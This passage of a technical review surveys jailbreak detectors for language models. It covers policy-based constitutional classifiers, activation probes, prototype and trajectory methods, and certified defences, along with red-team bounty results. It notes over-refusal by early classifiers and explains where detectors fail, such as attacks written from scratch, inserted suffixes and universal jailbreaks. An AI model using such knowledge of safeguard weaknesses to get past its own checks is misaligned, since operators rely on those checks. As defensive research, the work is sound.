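One drawback of these detectors is that someone has to define harm. The operator's rules may determine whether a question about pesticides is acceptable, but not whether a picture shows a cat. On 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients, a "jailbreak" includes unprofessional and off-topic messages. A detector there could be right to flag a student for chatting with a simulated patient about football, which would be a false alarm almost anywhere else. Nguyen, Le and colleagues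 (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, trained language models to rate each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and passed the four ratings to a simple classifier. Among 281 new messages, their most accurate version found 50 of 61 jailbreaks and raised 17 false alarms.

### Classifiers that follow a written policy

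Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of risk categories. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested its third version on four collections of harmful and harmless texts. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.73, while detectors they fitted to each collection reached 0.88 to 0.99. The comparison favours the fitted detectors because each collection defines harm differently. BeaverTails, for example, labels each question together with its answer, so the same question can be labelled safe in one pair and unsafe in another.

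Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used the policy itself to produce the training data. Their system protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built it as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
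2. Have a language model without safety training write questions and answers for every category.
3. Translate and paraphrase these texts, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model generate further attacks.
4. Add harmless texts from other sources, to reduce false positives.
5. Fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

The designers can cover a new kind of harm by rewriting the list and generating new data. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content, because a classifier that saw chemistry only in harmful examples would probably learn to flag all chemistry.

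The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because users see the text while the model is still writing it. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_{T'})\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the full answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and $p$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $T'$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy that Metzen and colleagues used for images, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$, the usual loss for predicting the next token, serves as a regulariser. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, so no classifier can be right at every early token. The cross-entropy is lowest when each estimate equals the probability that an answer with this beginning will turn out harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold at any token, the system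 stops the answer. It cannot take that decision back, so during training the designers gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far.

In the main test, about 183 active participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. They had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none contained more than five answers with full detail. One apparent success came from a programming error, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

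This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product. A later version, with smaller classifiers and a policy limited to chemical weapons, did better on harmless traffic. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It required 23.7% more compute. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built from techniques missing from the training data, it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Human testers did not attack this version, so the study does not show that one system can both withstand thousands of hours of attack and refuse few harmless requests.

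### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then put a smaller classifier in front of it. Paid testers tried to obtain answers to eight questions, and a strategy that obtained answers to more than five of them in at least half the usual detail counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

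| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |

The second system appears twice as robust as the first, but the evidence is weak. If the two were equally robust, testers would still find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much.

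In the third system, the small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large classifier. It does not refuse anything itself, so its false alarms only add computation. Each of its checks takes about a third as much computation as a check by the large classifier. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses as much computation as 33 large checks and the second uses as much as 10, which agrees with the reported 77% share for the first stage. Together with newer models and other improvements, this two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

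The final version also uses the protected model's own activations. A linear probe computes, at each token $t$,

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ are the activations at that token, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. A single odd token could still trigger a false alarm. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the value inside the brackets over a window of several tokens. If one token in a window of ten has a value of 10 and the others have −2, the average is −0.8, which still counts as harmless.

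The probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a separate classifier together examine whatever it flags. They work better together than either does alone because they respond to partly different signals. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of these may have been genuine attacks, so the false positive rate is probably lower. The system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, which used about 50% more than the pair of separate classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

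### Activation patterns in eight models

Anyone with access to a model's weights can build an activation detector, and several groups have done so on openly available models. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. Three had only basic training on text, three had also been trained to follow instructions, one was a Llama model with its safety training disabled, and one was Mamba, which has a different architecture.

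For each layer, they stack the activations of all prompts into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and activation $j$, and approximate it as

$$X_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{jr}.$$

This reduces each prompt $n$ to 20 numbers, $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n20}$, which a simple classifier learns to use to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The classifier achieved high F1 scores on all eight models, and the early layers already separated the two kinds of prompt well.

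Kadali and Papalexakis also used the scores to block jailbreaks in the Llama model without safety training, by skipping every layer whose activations gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless ones. Skipping only the attention components, which combine information from different tokens, stopped 61 and disrupted 8. They counted an incoherent answer to a jailbreak prompt as a success for the defense.

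These results provide little evidence about new attacks. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones, and most relied on invented personas, role play or orders to ignore safety rules. Neither set included adversarial suffixes or other optimised attacks.

### Distances to known prompts

Distance-based scores from image work, such as the Mahalanobis score, also have descendants for prompts. Qiu and Li call theirs JDPI. It does not use the protected model's activations but those of a separate sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers. They first fine-tune this encoder so that harmful texts move closer to one another and away from harmless ones. They then divide each class into 4 to 12 clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. If a new text lies at distance $d_h$ from the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ from the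 nearest harmless one, its score is

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}.$$

With $d_h = 0.2$, $d_b = 0.6$ and $T = 0.5$, the score is 0.69. A smaller $T$ would push it closer to 1.

For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the output of the same encoder. This classifier needed its own set of labelled examples, so JDPI used 66–75% fewer labels in total. The table gives results for texts from the same collections as the training data.

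| Texts | Classifier accuracy | JDPI accuracy | JDPI true positives | JDPI false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak, prompts | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 4.9% |
| BeaverTails, questions with answers | 82.2% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 15.1% |
| TomGibbs, complete prompts | 95.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 11.0% |

On the first two collections, the prototypes work almost as well as the classifier. The main reason is the fine-tuned encoder, which raised JDPI's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points.

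Both detectors lose much of their accuracy on texts from a collection they were not trained on. Qiu and Li tested all 12 combinations of a training collection with a different test collection. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some texts, and detectors trained on one worked well on the other. In the other ten cases, the average accuracy was 68.0% for JDPI and 66.1% for the classifier. In four of those ten, Llama Guard 3 had a higher AUC on the test collection than JDPI did. An operator who cannot collect labelled examples from the system's own traffic therefore has much less reason to prefer the fitted detector.

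### Following a prompt through the layers

A detector that reads one layer can miss a signal that appears in another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, therefore record how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. Their detector, MTK, works in four steps:

1. Collect 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and store their activations at every layer.
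2. At each layer, rank all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references.
4. Compare the resulting list, with one number per layer, with the lists of harmless prompts. An isolation forest does this by splitting the data at random values and treating a list as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

If a prompt's ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, the average rank is 5.5. If 20 harmful references are closer than any harmless one, it is 25.5. Because ranks do not depend on the scale of the activations, the same method is easier to apply to different models. Zhang and colleagues expect a harmless prompt to stay among harmless references throughout. They expect a jailbreak prompt to start near the harmful request it contains and then drift towards the harmless references, because the model ends up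 treating it as acceptable.

They tested MTK on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against ten families of attack that were absent from training. The average AUC was between 0.923 and 0.953, depending on the model, and the lowest for any single attack was 0.835. Using all layers worked best. The second half of the layers alone did better than the first half, although Kadali and Papalexakis found that early layers already separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

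The attacks were new to the detector, but the requests inside them were less new because AdvBench supplied both some of the harmful references and the requests from which Zhang and colleagues made the test jailbreaks. With other combinations of reference collections, the AUC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, compared with 0.940 for the standard mixture. On three attacks, the average AUC rose from 0.838 with 200 references per class to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600, so the default setting may partly fit the test data.

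On Llama 2, MTK detected 95% of prompts with GCG suffixes at a false positive rate of 5%, five times the rate in the evaluation checklist for image detectors. A 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, 100 times the total number of prompts per million that Anthropic's 2026 system flags.

### Gradients and altered copies

Other detectors measure how the model reacts to a prompt. GradSafe computes how adjusting the parameters most relevant to safety would change the next-token loss, and checks for a pattern common to unsafe prompts. Gradient Cuff uses a "refusal loss", which falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a low refusal loss with a steep gradient suggests that the prompt is steering the model away from refusing.

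SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. Like feature squeezing for images, it relies on attacks being more fragile than ordinary inputs. If the model refuses each altered copy of a jailbreak prompt with probability 0.8, independently, then it refuses at least three of five copies 94% of the time. Using five copies requires the model to generate five responses instead of one.

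Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with their own. The table gives the average AUC over the ten attack families. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt, and HiddenDetect compares the activations with a direction that represents refusal.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
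| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.537 | 0.578 |

GradSafe does fairly well on Llama 2 but worse than guessing on Vicuna. It depends on how a model refuses, so it may not suit a model that refuses differently. SelfDefend, which checks the text from outside the model, has the least variation in performance between models.

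The figures for the older methods should be treated with caution, because they come from a paper that proposes a competing detector and are hard to reconcile with each other. In another of the paper's tests, SmoothLLM detected 95% of GCG prompts with 6% false positives, which implies an AUC of at least 0.89. Yet the main comparison gives SmoothLLM an AUC of 0.551 for GCG on Llama 2. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which may explain the gap. If so, the choice of harmless prompts affects the result more than most differences between detectors do.

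### Erasing parts of the prompt

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, guarantees that if a safety filter flags a prompt, the method will still reject that prompt after an attacker adds a suffix of up to $d$ tokens. The filter can be any classifier that always gives the same result for the same text. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

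If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. If the filter flags $P$, the method rejects the prompt, whatever the suffix contains and however much the attacker knows. So if the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, the method is guaranteed to catch at least 95% of the same requests with suffixes of up to $d$ tokens.

The guarantee depends on the filter recognising the plain request, on the suffix being short enough and on its position. If the attacker can insert a block of tokens anywhere, the method has to try deleting every possible block, which raises the number of checks from 21 to about 3,800 for a prompt of 200 tokens and blocks of up to 20. The guarantee also doesn't cover jailbreak prompts written from scratch, because deleting the end of a story does not necessarily leave a plain harmful request.

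As with altered copies of an image, checking more versions of a prompt also produces more false alarms. The versions are nearly identical, so the filter will mostly make the same errors on them, but the method's false positive rate cannot be lower than the filter's own.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, offers a different guarantee, which covers small numerical changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The classifier reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's embedding. If an attacker can shift every number in every embedding by at most $\delta$, the state can move by at most

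$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|_\infty}{1-\|A\|_\infty},$$

provided that $\|A\|_\infty < 1$. Here $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\|B\|_\infty = 1$, the bound is 0.1 if $\|A\|_\infty = 0.9$ and 1 if it is 0.99. A text is certified if no permitted shift can change its label. Training the classifier to keep $\|A\|_\infty$ below 1 raised the certified share of a set of online comments from 41% to 59%.

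This proof applies to a simple linear classifier of toxic comments, not to the jailbreak detector in the same paper. It also has little relevance to edits to real text, which replace or add whole tokens.

### Topic, format or attack

A detector with a high score may have learned to recognise harmful topics, the format of jailbreak prompts or something specific to a successful attack. Distinguishing these cases requires a test set with several kinds of prompt. The table shows how a detector responds if it has learned only the topic or only the format.

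| Prompt | Topic only | Format only | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request on an ordinary topic | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless request with alarming words | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak format | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Plain harmful request | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak format | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A test set made up of only the first and last kinds cannot distinguish any of these detectors from a perfect one.

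Thapliyal's results suggest that word choice alone can be enough to do well on common benchmarks. A logistic regression on the average of a prompt's token embeddings had an AUC of 1.0 on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench. It took the embeddings from a model with 130 million parameters, without running the model's layers. Averaging discards word order, so such a detector cannot tell who does what to whom. The JailbreakBench score is weaker evidence than the other two, because the training data for the paper's detectors contained 100 of that benchmark's goals and it has only 100 harmful behaviours. AdvBench and HarmBench were new to the detector. Of the 80 harmless prompts, 50 touched on sensitive subjects, so the regression may have picked up differences in phrasing as well as topic.

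Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A question about Harry Potter's criminal history is a typical example. They set each detector's threshold for about 5% false positives on ordinary prompts, then measured how many of the alarming ones it flagged. SelfDefend flagged 55%, and HSF, a small classifier on the last layer's activations, flagged 32%. Gradient Cuff flagged 12%, GradSafe 9%, SmoothLLM 4% and MTK 2%. MTK had an advantage, since 200 of its harmless references came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. When the other detectors were trained on similar examples, most raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks.

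JDPI can also flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. Qiu and Li applied it to conversations and, after each new message, scored everything the user had written so far. It flagged none of the 168 entirely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 that used harmful words for a harmless purpose. When it scored only the latest message, the rates rose to 29% and 75%, so including the earlier messages reduced false alarms.

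The format of the prompts probably explains much of what Kadali and Papalexakis found. Their classifier worked on models without safety training, so the signal it detects cannot depend on a conflict between the request and a learned refusal. An instruction to play a character without morals is easy to recognise from the activations of any model that represents the text, which would also explain why the early layers were enough.

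The best evidence that a detector can use more than a prompt's format comes from WildJailbreak, which contains harmless requests written to look like attacks. All the test prompts were written this way, and just under half were harmless. JDPI, trained on prompts from the same source, flagged 95.3% of the harmful prompts and 4.9% of the harmless ones. But its accuracy on WildJailbreak fell to 61–64% when it was trained on BeaverTails or TomGibbs instead.

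A detector of harmful topics may be good enough for an operator if few users have legitimate reasons to discuss them. It would suit a shop's customer-service assistant better than a tool for chemists or security researchers, whose ordinary work involves those topics.

### Layers and the cost of an attack

Many published prompt defences have failed tests by attackers who knew about them, including four detectors that Zhang and colleagues examined.

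Defenders reply that an imperfect detector can still be useful. Sharma and colleagues compare their system to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. On a sample of their testers' prompts, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so the second classifier stopped about three quarters of what the first let through. Layers help most when they fail on different prompts, which is why Anthropic's 2026 system combines a probe with a separate classifier.

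They also argue that a dangerous project takes many steps, and that a person without expertise needs a reliable answer to each. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each step had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would be 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration. Independence is its weakest assumption, because a strategy that works for one step may well work for the next, which is why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

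The evidence on how much effort attacks require comes mainly from the time testers needed. They found four strategies against the separate input and output classifiers that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such strategy against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. A single case is weak evidence that the time needed rose fourfold, and the two-stage system, which uses less compute, did not clearly show the same increase. High-risk vulnerabilities in that system took an average of 33 hours to find. No participant in the reward programme found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

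A hundred hours is a serious obstacle for someone acting alone on impulse but a modest one for an organised group. The obstacle shrinks once somebody publishes a working strategy, because later users do not have to repeat the search. The operator then has to notice the attack and retrain the classifier, though synthetic training data should make retraining faster.
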